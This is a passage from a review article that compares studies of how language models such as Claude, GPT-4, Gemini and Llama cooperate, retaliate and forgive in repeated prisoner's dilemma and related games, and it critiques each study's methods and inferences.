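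Even the wording of a one-round record affected some models' choices. In the prompt for the second round, Pal and colleagues changed "In the previous round" to "In the first round" and "This is a new round" to "This is the second round", but kept the information about past moves the same. Llama's cooperation after DD rose from 28 to 50 out of 50, and its cooperation after CD fell from 13 to 3. Its choices had roughly matched generous tit-for-tat, but with the new wording they closely matched Forgiver. Gemini's cooperation after DD fell from 21 to 4. Pal and colleagues say in the main text that the results for the first two rounds coincide with the original experiment, which is fair for Claude and GPT-4o but not for Llama or Gemini.

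The new wording also indicates that the game has just begun, and a player could reasonably be more patient in round 2 than later. The experiment can't separate that patience from a response to the phrasing itself. Either way, a rule that used only the last round's outcome would have made the same choice under both wordings.

### Nash equilibria, partners and rivals

Pal and colleagues also asked whether the models' answers would make good strategies. A strategy is a Nash equilibrium if a player whose opponent uses it can do no better than to use it too. A partner is a Nash equilibrium that also cooperates fully with a copy of itself (*Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, 2024). A rival, such as a player who always defects, never earns less than its opponent, whatever strategy the opponent uses.

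There are infinitely many possible opponents, but for a memory-one strategy it is enough to check the deterministic ones. Such an opponent has five decisions, each either C or D, so there are 2⁵, or 32, of them. A strategy that uses two rounds has 21 decisions, which gives 2²¹, or about two million.

*Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes most well-known strategies as either partners or rivals. Most memory-one strategies are neither, so a model that picked its five probabilities at random would almost certainly be neither. In an infinitely repeated game, the baseline strategies of all five models qualified as partners. GPT-4o's grim trigger was also a rival. It can lose 5 points in one betrayal, but this doesn't affect its average over infinitely many rounds.

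With a 1% chance of stopping after each round, only GPT-4o and Llama still had Nash equilibrium strategies. Claude narrowly lost its status as a partner. Against its strategy, Forgiver, a player who always defects scores 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, for a long-run average of 3, the same as under mutual cooperation. If the game may stop, each 5 counts slightly more than the 1 that follows it, so at a 1% stopping probability the defector averages about 3.01 points a round. Pal and colleagues drew a million random memory-one opponents and found that about 2% of them could earn more against Claude's strategy than it earns against itself.

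When the models saw two rounds, Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 were partners and the other two were not. Because Claude now retaliates for longer, an opponent that always defects scores 5, 1, 1 in each cycle. Its average of 2.33 is clearly less than it would earn by cooperating. Llama cooperates with the same opponent in two rounds out of every three, so the opponent averages 3.67, more than it would earn by cooperating.

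None of this shows that a model plays tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat, grim trigger, Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift are all partners under Axelrod's payoffs when the game has no end. A model can therefore pass this test while responding to its own past defections in any of several ways.

### Changing the length of the game and the payoffs

Pal and colleagues next added a line telling the models that each round had a 1%, 10%, 20% or 50% chance of being the last. Theory predicts that the models would forgive less as that chance rose, and perhaps stop cooperating altogether.

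Claude played Forgiver at every stopping probability. At 50%, a player who always defected against it would average about 3.67 points a round, and all of the million random opponents could score more than Claude's strategy earns against itself. Llama did not respond to the size of the probability either, but adding the line that stated it changed Llama's play. Without that line, Llama cooperated 13 times out of 50 after CD, 49 after DC and 28 after DD. With a 1% stopping probability, all three counts fell to zero and Llama played grim trigger. It did the same at the other probabilities, with two exceptions in the whole set. A game with a 1% chance of stopping lasts 100 rounds on average, so the chance of it ending gives little reason to stop forgiving.

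GPT-5 came closest to what theory predicts. Its cooperation after DC fell from 43 at a 1% stopping probability to 42, 39 and finally 9 at 50%. Gemini became less likely to cooperate in the opening round as the stopping probability rose, while GPT-4o's cooperation after DD moved up and down with no clear trend. The supplement's two sets of counts for Gemini and GPT-4o disagree, but both show these patterns.

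Grim trigger is a sensible choice for a short game. At a stopping probability of 50%, a player who cooperates with grim trigger expects 6 points. One who always defects against it also expects 6, with 5 from the first round and 1 from all later rounds combined. Llama's strategy was therefore still a partner strategy, but only just. GPT-4o still cooperated in the opening round and after CC, which conflicts with an earlier finding about GPT-4. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* reported that GPT-4 defected in every round once the prompt mentioned a stopping probability, even a very small one.

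Pal and colleagues varied the payoffs using a version of the game in which a player who cooperates gives up x points and the other player gains 10. Each player gets 10 points if both cooperate and x points if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 + x and the cooperator gets 0. The researchers tested every whole-number value of x from 0 to 10.

Claude's counts were identical for x from 0 to 9, all of them Forgiver. At x = 10 they became 50, 50, 0, 50 and 0, which is exactly tit-for-tat. But at that cost, mutual defection pays 10 points, the same as mutual cooperation, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Claude therefore played tit-for-tat only when there was nothing to gain from getting out of mutual defection. (Two tables in the supplement swap the strategy names for x = 9 and x = 10, but the counts are clear.)

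Forgiver becomes exploitable well before that point. A player who always defects against it alternates between scoring 10 + x and x points, an average of 5 + x per round. Once x is above 5, this exceeds the 10 points from mutual cooperation, so opponents do better by exploiting Claude, but Claude did not adjust its strategy.

The other models did adjust to some extent. GPT-4o played win-stay, lose-shift when x was 0 or 1. When x was 2 or more, it played grim trigger, though it occasionally cooperated again after DD. Gemini's opening-round cooperation fell from 50 out of 50 at x = 0 to 5 at x = 9. GPT-5 cooperated less often after DC and DD as x rose, though not at every step. Llama's cooperation after a betrayal varied irregularly, with counts of 43, 13, 30, 17 and 5 as x went from 1 to 5.

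When the prompt described a single round with no further interaction, Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated in 50 trials, and Gemini cooperated 8 times. These four models therefore respond to whether the game will continue, which is evidence that Claude doesn't ignore the game's structure, despite its otherwise steady choices. Llama cooperated all 50 times, even though nobody could reward it for doing so.

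Llama's cooperation in the one-round game could partly reflect a preference for the label L or for whichever option comes first, since L was the cooperative option and was listed first in every prompt. Such a preference can't explain all of Llama's play, because the model chose R fairly often in other prompts, but the experiments don't show how much of its play is due to this preference.

### Adding one sentence

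In the last set of single-prompt experiments, Pal and colleagues added one sentence of advice to the original prompt. The table lists the closest strategy for each model, using the supplement's names. Many matches are approximate.

| Added sentence | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Try to get more points than the other agent." | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Grim trigger |
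| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible." | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect |
| "Maximize your own number of points." | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger |
| "Think about winning." | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Grim trigger | Grim trigger |
| "Play like a pro." | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger |
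| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit." | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare." | Forgiver | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Think about fair outcomes." | Forgiver | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Be a saint." | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Forgiver |

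Most of this is unsurprising, since a model that follows instructions ought to exploit its opponent when told to. The instruction to maximise its own points is more revealing, because it adds almost nothing to the original prompt, which already defined the reward as the total points over all rounds. Yet Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o went from usually or always cooperating in the opening round to never cooperating in it. Defecting first is a poor way to maximise points in a long game against an opponent that retaliates. The models seem to have treated the instruction as a cue to be selfish, without working out which strategy would earn the most.

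"Play like a pro" has no obvious moral content, but it lowered Claude's cooperation after DC from 50 to 5, so Claude would now keep exploiting an opponent that didn't retaliate. The same phrase switched Llama to grim trigger, as mentioning a stopping probability in the prompt had done.

The oddest result is Llama's response to the advice "Be a saint". Llama forgave a betrayal in 13 of 50 trials without any advice, but never when told to be a saint. The other four models forgave every time when given that advice.

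None of the nine added sentences made any model play tit-for-tat. The cooperative ones made every model cooperate after DD, where tit-for-tat defects. After DC, tit-for-tat always cooperates, but with the competitive sentences no model did so in more than 16 of 50 trials. The baseline, added sentences, stopping probabilities and payoffs give 25 versions of the one-round prompt and 125 combinations of prompt and model. Only one combination, Claude at x = 10, matched tit-for-tat exactly.

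### Whether single prompts predict a whole game

The main advantage of this method is that it fills in the DC and DD columns, which stay empty when both players keep cooperating. Researchers can also use the answers to predict how the model would play against opponents it has never faced, and Pal and colleagues used them to run simulated tournaments.

Such predictions assume that a model would answer the same way in the middle of a real game, and the two-round experiment gives reason to doubt this. Shown only DC, Claude cooperated 50 times out of 50. When the prompt also included the round before, Claude still did so if that round was CD, but never cooperated if it was CC, DC or DD. The one-round answer therefore matches the one case in which Claude's defection had been retaliation, not the average of the two-round answers. Likewise, Claude always cooperated after DD when it saw one round,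 but never when the prompt showed that a betrayal had come first.

If one extra round can reverse a model's choice, ten or fifty might reverse it again. *The Memory Curse* (2026) argues that longer histories make models less cooperative. Its prompt asked the model to reason briefly before choosing and reminded it that the other player would see its current action in later rounds, whereas Pal and colleagues' prompt asked for one letter and gave no such reminder.

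Some of the records also show moves the model would be unlikely to make. Claude never defected after CC when shown only one round, so a prompt that reports CC followed by DC describes a defection Claude probably would not have chosen. Claude then keeps defecting, perhaps because the prompt presents it as that kind of player. This matters less for CD, since any opponent can produce it by defecting once, and the CD answers are the steadiest in the data for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o.

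The possibility that the results depend on wording is harder to dismiss. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes a test for this in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The experimenter keeps the payoffs fixed, varies how the prompt describes the player, the game and the past rounds, and runs 30 simulations of each version. Pal and colleagues varied a good deal, but they didn't swap L and R or systematically reword the record of past rounds. The accidental rewording in their second-round prompt was enough to change which strategy Llama's choices matched most closely.

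The five models also don't represent language models in general. GPT-4o and GPT-5 come from the same company, yet one played grim trigger and the other always cooperated after mutual defection. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* likewise reports that cooperation differs between providers and between generations of models.

Pal and colleagues had the models play ten-round games with the whole record in the prompt. These games are only a partial check on the isolated decisions. Only GPT-5 ever defected, and only in a known last round. Claude and GPT-4o cooperated even then, although they had defected in all 50 trials of the one-round game, where the incentives are the same. So a model can choose differently in an isolated decision than in the equivalent one at the end of a cooperative game. The games don't allow this comparison for retaliation,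 because no model ever had to choose a move after CD, DC or DD.

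## What models do after a defection in full games

The five models in Pal and colleagues' full games never betrayed each other early enough for the other to respond. To see retaliation in a running game, researchers usually have to introduce the betrayal themselves. Elif Akata and colleagues did this with GPT-4, and the claim that language models retaliate and don't forgive comes largely from their result. They released *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* in 2023 and published a longer version in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025.

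### GPT-4 and the opponent that defects once

Each game lasted ten rounds, as stated in the prompt. The players chose between J and F and saw the full record of choices and points. Each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 0.

Akata and colleagues tested GPT-4, two older OpenAI models (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003), Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B. The models played each other and three scripted opponents. One always cooperated, one always defected, and one defected in round 1 and cooperated in the other nine. The table shows how many times each model defected in ten rounds, with its points in brackets. The italic rows show what four of the rules described earlier would do.

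| Player | Opponent always cooperates | Opponent defects in round 1 only | Opponent always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 (80) | 9 (90) | 9 (45) |
| text-davinci-003 | 9 (98) | 1 (74) | 4 (20) |
| Claude 2 | 9 (98) | 8 (88) | 8 (40) |
| text-davinci-002 | 0 (80) | 0 (72) | 0 (0) |
| Llama 2 70B | 0 (80) | 0 (72) | 0 (0) |
| *Tit-for-tat* | 0 (80) | 1 (74) | 9 (45) |
| *Grim trigger* | 0 (80) | 9 (90) | 9 (45) |
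| *Win-stay, lose-shift* | 0 (80) | 9 (90) | 5 (25) |
| *Forgiver* | 0 (80) | 1 (74) | 5 (25) |

In the middle column, GPT-4 cooperated in round 1 but the other player defected. GPT-4 then defected in each of the next nine rounds, even though the other player cooperated in all of them. Tit-for-tat would have defected only in round 2.

This game alone can't show that GPT-4 was playing grim trigger, because win-stay, lose-shift makes the same ten moves. Against the player that always defects, though, win-stay, lose-shift would have gone back to cooperation every other round. GPT-4 never did, so its row matches grim trigger in all three columns. This only excludes the textbook version of win-stay, lose-shift, which counts mutual defection as a loss. Mutual defection earned 5 points here, half the maximum, and a version that counts 5 points as a win would also have kept defecting.

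A third explanation is that GPT-4 kept defecting because it knew which round was last. By backward induction, the equilibrium policy in a ten-round game is to defect in every round, and Akata and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's continual defection fits this policy. GPT-4's other games make this explanation less likely. It cooperated in all ten rounds against the opponent that always cooperated and against a copy of itself, although defecting in round 10 would have earned it 2 more points with no risk of punishment. In further experiments on the last round, Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 did not adjust its play there, and they suggested that it may lack a mechanism for backward induction.

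Of the five models, only GPT-4 clearly retaliated. Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 never defected against anyone. Claude 2 defected eight or nine times against all three scripted opponents, so its defections after a betrayal are not evidence of retaliation. If text-davinci-003 had been tested only against the opponent that defected once, it could have been mistaken for tit-for-tat, because it scored 74 points with a single defection, just as tit-for-tat would. But it defected nine times against constant cooperation and only four times against constant defection, which is close to the opposite of tit-for-tat.

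The well-known evidence on GPT-4 is also limited. Every defection rate in the paper's table of pairings is a multiple of 10%, so each one probably comes from a single ten-round game. In the game against Claude 2, GPT-4 defected seven times and scored 43 points. That total is only possible if both models cooperated in one round, both defected in seven, and GPT-4 cooperated while Claude 2 defected in the other two. GPT-4 therefore cooperated at least once after Claude 2 had already defected, which a player using grim trigger would never do.

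### What changed when GPT-4 knew more

Akata and colleagues repeated the single-defection game with many prompts. They changed the order of the options, the letters that named them, and whether the payoffs were points, dollars or coins. They also tried two cover stories, longer games, an explicit goal, and payoffs described in words. Against this opponent, tit-for-tat reaches mutual cooperation in 80% of rounds. GPT-4 reached it in at most 10% of rounds for all but two combinations of labels and payoff units, and those two both used coins. Its failure to return to cooperation doesn't seem to depend on one wording.

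Information about the opponent made more difference. When the prompt said that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, including the first, when it had nothing to retaliate for. So it could exploit an opponent it knew would not retaliate. It did not exploit the opponent that always cooperated, but in that game it had not been told what the opponent would do, and it never defected, so it could not see how many points defecting would earn.

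In another version of the prompt, Akata and colleagues added that the other player could sometimes make mistakes. They took the idea from an experiment with people, who forgave more when they knew that a defection might be accidental. With this prompt, GPT-4 retaliated in round 2 and went back to cooperating in round 3, as tit-for-tat and Forgiver do against this opponent.

This last result is hard to explain if GPT-4 was only maximizing points. Defecting against someone who keeps cooperating is no less profitable when mistakes are possible, and by forgiving, GPT-4 gave up 16 of the 90 points it could have had. The result would make sense if GPT-4's play depended on how it interpreted the first defection. A simpler possibility is that the sentence worked as a hint to be lenient. Testing GPT-4 against the opponent suggested earlier, which defects once and then plays tit-for-tat, would help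 distinguish a grudge from exploitation.

Human opponents can also punish continued defection. In one experiment, 195 people played ten rounds against GPT-4. For about half of them, the researchers had GPT-4 predict the person's next move before choosing its own. This slightly increased mutual cooperation but made no detectable difference to the participants' scores. The comparison doesn't show how GPT-4 reacted to individual defections.

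### A betrayal followed by an apology

A newer model did forgive, in a game where players choose an amount instead of cooperating or defecting. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had pairs of agents play a Cournot game, an economic model in which two firms each decide how much to produce. The more the firms produce in total, the less each unit earns. The agents used Gemini Pro, and the paper cites the February 2026 documentation for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so this is the most recent model in the tests discussed here.

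If the two firms produce x and y, the first earns x(15 − x − y). At the Nash equilibrium, each produces 5 units and earns 25. If each produces only 3.75, each earns about 28.1, the highest equal profit available. But if one firm produces 3.75, the other can earn the most by producing 5.625, which earns it about 31.6 and leaves the first with about 21.1. The incentives are those of a prisoner's dilemma, except that firms can cooperate or defect to varying degrees.

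The two agents started at 5 and worked their way down to 3.75 by round 5. In round 6, Yao and colleagues overrode the opponent's choice and set it to 5.625. The agent responded by raising its own production to 5. In round 7 they set the opponent's production to 2.5, well below the cooperative level, as an apology, and the agent returned to 3.75. (The paper lists the retaliation under round 6, although with simultaneous moves the agent couldn't have responded until round 7.)

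The paper calls this tit-for-tat, which is true in the broad sense that the agent retaliated after a betrayal and cooperated again after the opponent did. But a player that copied its opponent's last move would have produced 5.625 and then 2.5. The agent instead went to the equilibrium quantity and then back to the cooperative one. It looks more like a player that chooses between two quantities, one for partners it trusts and one for everybody else. Researchers couldn't see this difference in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, which has only two moves.

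The return to 3.75 is also evidence against exploitation. If the agent had expected its opponent to stay at 2.5, its most profitable choice would have been 6.25, which would have earned it about 39 instead of about 33. Grim trigger doesn't fit either, since an agent playing it would have kept punishing. It is unclear whether the agent needed an apology. GPT-4's opponent simply resumed cooperating, while this agent's opponent made a sacrifice, and Yao and colleagues did not test a plain return to 3.75.

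They also describe the agent's motives with two fitted numbers, one for the weight it puts on the opponent's profit and one for how much it dislikes producing a different amount. They report that the first fell to 0 after the betrayal and returned to 1 after the apology, while the second returned to 0. But the formula they use for earlier rounds, (15 − 2x − y)/y, gives 2 rather than 1 for the quantities 3.75 and 2.5. The quantities support the claim that the agent resumed cooperation, but not that its concern for the opponent returned to exactly its old level.

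A bigger problem is that the prompt may have told the agents how to respond to betrayal. In the study's other game, the sample prompt tells agents to match a cooperative opponent and punish one that exploits them, so a model that did this would only be following instructions. The sample prompt for the Cournot game contains no such advice, but the paper doesn't say which wording it used in the betrayal test. It also doesn't give the number of runs. Until someone repeats the test with a neutral prompt, the result is a good example of Gemini forgiving, but it doesn't measure how often Gemini forgives.

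### Generous and extortionate opponents

Jung and colleagues collected many responses to betrayal by having models play four opponents that chose their moves partly at random. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each opponent. The prompt stated the number of rounds and told the model to maximise its total score.

The stronger of the two extortionate opponents defects in the first round and never cooperates right after the model defects. If the model has just cooperated, the opponent cooperates 69% of the time when it had also cooperated and 54% of the time when it had defected. The stronger generous opponent cooperates in the first round and whenever the model has just cooperated. If the model has just defected, this opponent still cooperates 18% of the time when it had itself cooperated and 36% of the time when both had defected.

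The models were small, and anyone can download them. Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Think are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B are ordinary chat models.

| Model | Cooperation rate with generous opponents minus rate with extortionate ones | P(C after CC) − P(C after CD) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.53 | 0.93 |
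| DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Gemma | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Olmo | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Llama | −0.12 | −0.28 |

Qwen retaliated almost every time. Its cooperation rate was 0.93 higher after mutual cooperation than after a betrayal, so it must have cooperated after at least 93% of rounds of mutual cooperation and after at most 7% of betrayals. Olmo and Gemma hardly retaliated, and Llama cooperated more often after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation. Jung and colleagues do not report what the models did after their own defections, so Qwen's result is also consistent with strategies other than tit-for-tat.

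Against the extortionate opponents, the reasoning models' games ended up close to mutual defection. Jung and colleagues see this as a failure of coordination and conclude that reasoning models put immediate rewards ahead of long-term trust. But tit-for-tat, the strategy that won Axelrod's tournaments, would end up there too. It cooperates in round 1 while the opponent defects, so it defects in round 2. If the opponent cooperates in round 2, tit-for-tat cooperates in round 3, but the opponent then defects in response to tit-for-tat's defection in round 2. The two never cooperate in the same round, and once they both defect in the same round, neither cooperates again. Low scores against an extortionist are therefore compatible with playing tit-for-tat.

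The better evidence for short-sightedness is in Qwen's written reasoning. In one example, it supposes that the opponent will cooperate with probability p, works out that cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 4p + 1, and defects because 4p + 1 is always larger. This assumes that the opponent will behave the same way whatever Qwen does. But by the same calculation Qwen should also defect after mutual cooperation, which it almost never did, so this reasoning can't have determined most of its moves.

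Jung and colleagues then added a reminder that the best move for a single round may not give the highest total over the whole game. With the reminder, the gap between Qwen's cooperation with generous opponents and with extortionate ones grew from 0.53 to 0.80. Its retaliation after a betrayal barely changed, going from 0.93 to 0.91. The paper's summary table shows a much larger rise in retaliation among reasoning models, from 0.49 to 0.91, because it compares an average of three models with Qwen alone.

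### Sorting whole games into four strategies

A drop in cooperation after a betrayal is consistent with several strategies. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the strategy directly in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. They wrote programs that play always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift, and used them to generate 10,000 ten-round games against an opponent that moved at random. In some of these games, each move had a 5% chance of being flipped. They then trained a neural network to recognise which program had produced each sequence of moves, which it did with about 98% accuracy.

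The researchers next applied the network to games between language models. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large each played ten-round games against copies of themselves, in five languages and at three levels of stakes, for 1,800 games in total. The payoffs were penalties to keep as low as possible, and the prompt gave the number of rounds. Three smaller models played 30-round games. Jung and colleagues also studied Qwen3 8B and the other two models, which were the same size and version in both studies.

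| Label (% of each model's labels) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Mistral Large | GPT-4o | Qwen3 8B | Gemma-3 12B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 34 | 24 | 21 | 22 | 17 |
| Always defect | 19 | 25 | 32 | 27 | 13 | 16 |
| Tit-for-tat | 25 | 16 | 23 | 36 | 41 | 57 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 26 | 25 | 22 | 16 | 25 | 9 |

Huynh and colleagues gave half of the agents a cooperative personality and half a selfish one, in every combination, so these shares don't describe how the models play by default. The assigned personalities probably account for some of the games labelled always cooperate and always defect.

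Higher stakes also made the three larger models more cooperative, although in theory multiplying every penalty by the same number leaves the best choices unchanged. As the penalties rose from a tenth of the baseline to ten times the baseline, the share of always defect among these models fell from about 39% to 18%. Always cooperate and win-stay, lose-shift made up the difference, while tit-for-tat stayed roughly level. Among the smaller models, Llama reached about 60% tit-for-tat once the stakes were at the baseline or above.

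Language had a comparable effect. For the larger models, the share of cases labeled tit-for-tat ranged from 18% in Chinese to 23% in English and Vietnamese, and the share labeled win-stay, lose-shift ranged from 18% in Arabic to 29% in French. For the smaller models, the tit-for-tat share was 40% to 45% in every language, but the always-defect share ranged from 10% in Vietnamese to 34% in Arabic.

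The main difficulty is that the network knows only four strategies. Huynh and colleagues discarded the 19% of the larger models' games that they couldn't label with enough confidence. In the rest, any other strategy ended up under the nearest available label. The two probes described earlier show what this does to grim trigger and Forgiver, because each of them makes exactly the same moves as a strategy on the list:

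| Actual strategy | Matches, if the opponent defects once | Matches, if the opponent always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift | Tit-for-tat |
| Forgiver | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |

GPT-4's game against the opponent that defected once would count as win-stay, lose-shift, and its game against constant defection would count as tit-for-tat. A stricter confidence threshold wouldn't help, since both games match those strategies perfectly. Adding strategies to the list would help, but the games may be too short to tell more strategies apart. With a fifth strategy, the network's score on the artificial games fell from 0.98 to 0.83.

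Huynh and colleagues count a game with no defections under three strategies: always cooperate, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift. Some of the tit-for-tat in the table therefore comes from games with nothing to retaliate for. About a quarter of the labelled games for the larger models fitted more than one strategy.

The labels call for caution because the classifier study ranks three models in the opposite order to Jung and colleagues. Both studies tested Qwen3 8B, Gemma-3 12B and Llama-3.1 8B in 30-round games. Jung and colleagues found strong retaliation in Qwen, little in Gemma and the reverse of retaliation in Llama, while the classifier study found the most tit-for-tat in Llama and the least in Qwen.

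Games without defections can't explain Llama's 57% share for tit-for-tat, because each one adds just as much to win-stay, lose-shift, which has a share of only 9%. The two studies differ in their opponents, payoffs, languages and personalities, so Llama may have played differently in each, or the network may have misclassified some other pattern as tit-for-tat. Huynh and colleagues could test these explanations by reporting how often Llama cooperated after CC, CD, DC and DD in the games they already have.

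### Changing a move because it lost

A model labelled win-stay, lose-shift might defect after a betrayal because its last move scored badly, rather than in response to the opponent's defection itself. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, studied how models and people react to the last result in rock-paper-scissors, where there is no cooperation to withdraw and so no reaction can count as retaliation.

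Six models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, played 50-round matches of rock-paper-scissors. In 63 of 126 model runs, compared with 36 of 90 people, the next move depended detectably on whether the player had just won, lost or tied. People reacted in a variety of ways, while many of the models had a dominant habit of following a loss with the move that their losing move would have beaten. For example, a model that lost with paper against scissors switched to rock.

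Playing rock after losing to scissors works if the opponent repeats its move. Zheng and colleagues tested this habit against a program that usually repeated a winning move, and the models won 4.5 more rounds than the program on average. A second program usually followed a win with scissors by playing paper, which beats rock. The models mostly kept their habit and lost to this program by 6.4 rounds, while people beat it by the same margin.

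Models can therefore have a fixed reaction to losing that is unrelated to punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma, a model that changed any move that scored badly would defect after cooperating with a defector, which would look like retaliation, but it would also cooperate after mutual defection. GPT-4 kept defecting against an opponent that always defected, so this habit doesn't explain its play. It could explain the choices of some models that cooperated after mutual defection when Pal and colleagues showed them a single round.

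Zheng and colleagues also ran a prisoner's dilemma, but reported only overall cooperation rates. When the chance of another round increased from 50% to 75%, people's cooperation rose from 27% to 38%, while the models' stayed at about 38%. These rates don't show how the models respond to a defection, because a model could cooperate 38% of the time either by retaliating consistently or by ignoring its opponent.

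### Results by study

| Study | Models | Opponent | Retaliation found | Forgiveness found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akata and colleagues | GPT-4 | Defects in round 1, then cooperates | Yes, in all nine remaining rounds | None, unless the prompt said the opponent could make mistakes |
| Yao and colleagues | Gemini Pro | Betrays in round 6, apologises in round 7 | Yes, production rose from 3.75 to 5 | Yes, production returned to 3.75 |
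| Jung and colleagues | Five small open models | Two generous and two extortionate programs | Strong in Qwen, moderate in DeepSeek, weak in Gemma and Olmo, reversed in Llama | Not reported after the model's own defections |
| Huynh and colleagues | Three large and three small models | Copies of the same model with assigned personalities | Tit-for-tat was 21% of labels for the large models and 42% for the small ones | Unclear, because the labels can't separate Forgiver from grim trigger |
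| Zheng and colleagues | Six models, compared with people | Other models | Not measured in the prisoner's dilemma | Not measured |

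## How the length of the visible history changes play

A language model that plays tit-for-tat should make the same choices whether the prompt lists one past round or eighty. Pal and colleagues found that adding a second past round to the prompt changed some models' answers. Other researchers have tested much longer histories in full games.

A player that uses the older rounds could become either harsher or more lenient as more rounds become visible. Suppose an opponent has cooperated for a long time, defects once and then goes back to cooperating. The table shows how many times each of three simple players would defect in response.

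| Player's rule | One round visible | Ten rounds visible |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the opponent's last move | 1 | 1 |
| Defect if the opponent defected in any visible round | 1 | 10 |
| Do what the opponent did in most visible rounds | 1 | 0 |

When only one round is visible, all three rules are equivalent to tit-for-tat. When ten are visible, a player following the second rule responds to a single defection by defecting until that round is no longer visible, while a player following the third doesn't retaliate. Tit-for-tat depends only on the last round, so if a model retaliates more or less when it sees a longer history, that is evidence against tit-for-tat.

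### An opponent that always defects

In *Nicer Than Humans*, Nicolò Fontana, Francesco Pierri and Luca Maria Aiello varied how many past rounds Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 could see. They used Axelrod's payoffs, told the models that each game would last 100 rounds, and ran every game 100 times. The prompt called the moves "Cooperate" and "Defect". It also gave totals for both players' moves and points over the visible rounds, because Llama 2 had made mistakes when adding them up itself.

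Against an opponent that defected in every round, Llama 2 took five to ten rounds to settle into constant defection. When it was shown only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting until the end. When it was shown the whole history, it soon began to cooperate again, and its cooperation rate approached 100% after round 50.

The stage of the game can't explain this, because Llama 2 also reached round 50 when shown only the last ten rounds, and it kept defecting. The longer history added only older rounds, and the opponent had defected in every one. Seeing more defections therefore made Llama 2 more cooperative, the opposite of what we would expect if it were retaliating.

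Fontana and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 has a built-in preference for positive ideas such as cooperation, and that it is poor at using information in long prompts. When they asked the models about the rules, the totals and the moves in particular past rounds, most accuracy scores were between 80% and 100%, so Llama 2 seems to have read the record correctly but not acted on it. Neutral labels such as J and F would help test whether the word "Cooperate" was part of the cause.

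The length of the visible history made no significant difference to how Llama 3 or GPT-3.5 played. Llama 3 kept defecting even when it could see the full history. GPT-3.5 moved towards defection more slowly and settled at about 20% cooperation. Llama 3's result fits both tit-for-tat and grim trigger.

### Random opponents

Fontana and colleagues used a ten-round window for the rest of their experiments because, with that window, Llama 2 constantly defected against an opponent that always defected. They considered this the only logical reply. Llama 2's later results might therefore have been different with another window.

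In these experiments, the opponent cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Such opponents separate the rules well. A tit-for-tat player cooperates as often as its opponent does, to within one round, because it copies the opponent's moves. The other rules give quite different rates over 100 rounds:

| Rule | Opponent cooperates 0% of the time | 40% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1% | 41% | 80% | 100% |
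| Grim trigger | 1% | 2% | 5% | 100% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 50% | 50% | 51% | 100% |
| Forgiver | 50% | 63% | 83% | 100% |

Llama 3 looked most like grim trigger. It cooperated less than 30% of the time with every opponent that ever defected, and almost always with the one that always cooperated. Llama 2 rarely cooperated with opponents that cooperated up to 40% of the time. Above that, its cooperation rose steeply, most sharply between 60% and 70%. GPT-3.5 cooperated 20% to 40% of the time with opponents that mostly defected, and did not fully cooperate even with one that always cooperated.

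None of the three models followed the tit-for-tat row. Using the strategy frequency estimation method, Fontana and colleagues found that grim trigger fitted Llama 3 best throughout. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, the best fit changed from grim trigger to always cooperate once the opponent cooperated more than about 60% of the time. But a player can't choose between those two strategies at the start, because it doesn't yet know how often its opponent will cooperate. A simpler explanation is that Llama 2 cooperated when enough of the ten visible rounds showed cooperation, much like the third rule in the first table. The candidate strategies included no such rule.

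They also scored the models on Axelrod's traits. No model was nice, forgiving and retaliatory at once against any opponent.

*Nicer Than Humans* describes Llama 3 as exploitative in the abstract of the version published in 2025. That may be too strong, because exploiting an opponent looks the same as holding a grudge when the opponent never reacts to the model's moves.

### Windows of up to 80 rounds

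Jiayuan Liu and colleagues ran a much larger test in *The Memory Curse*. Seven open models played copies of themselves in four games of up to 500 rounds, with history windows of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 rounds. They ran each combination three times. The prompt stated a 99% chance of another round and asked the model to reason in writing before it chose.

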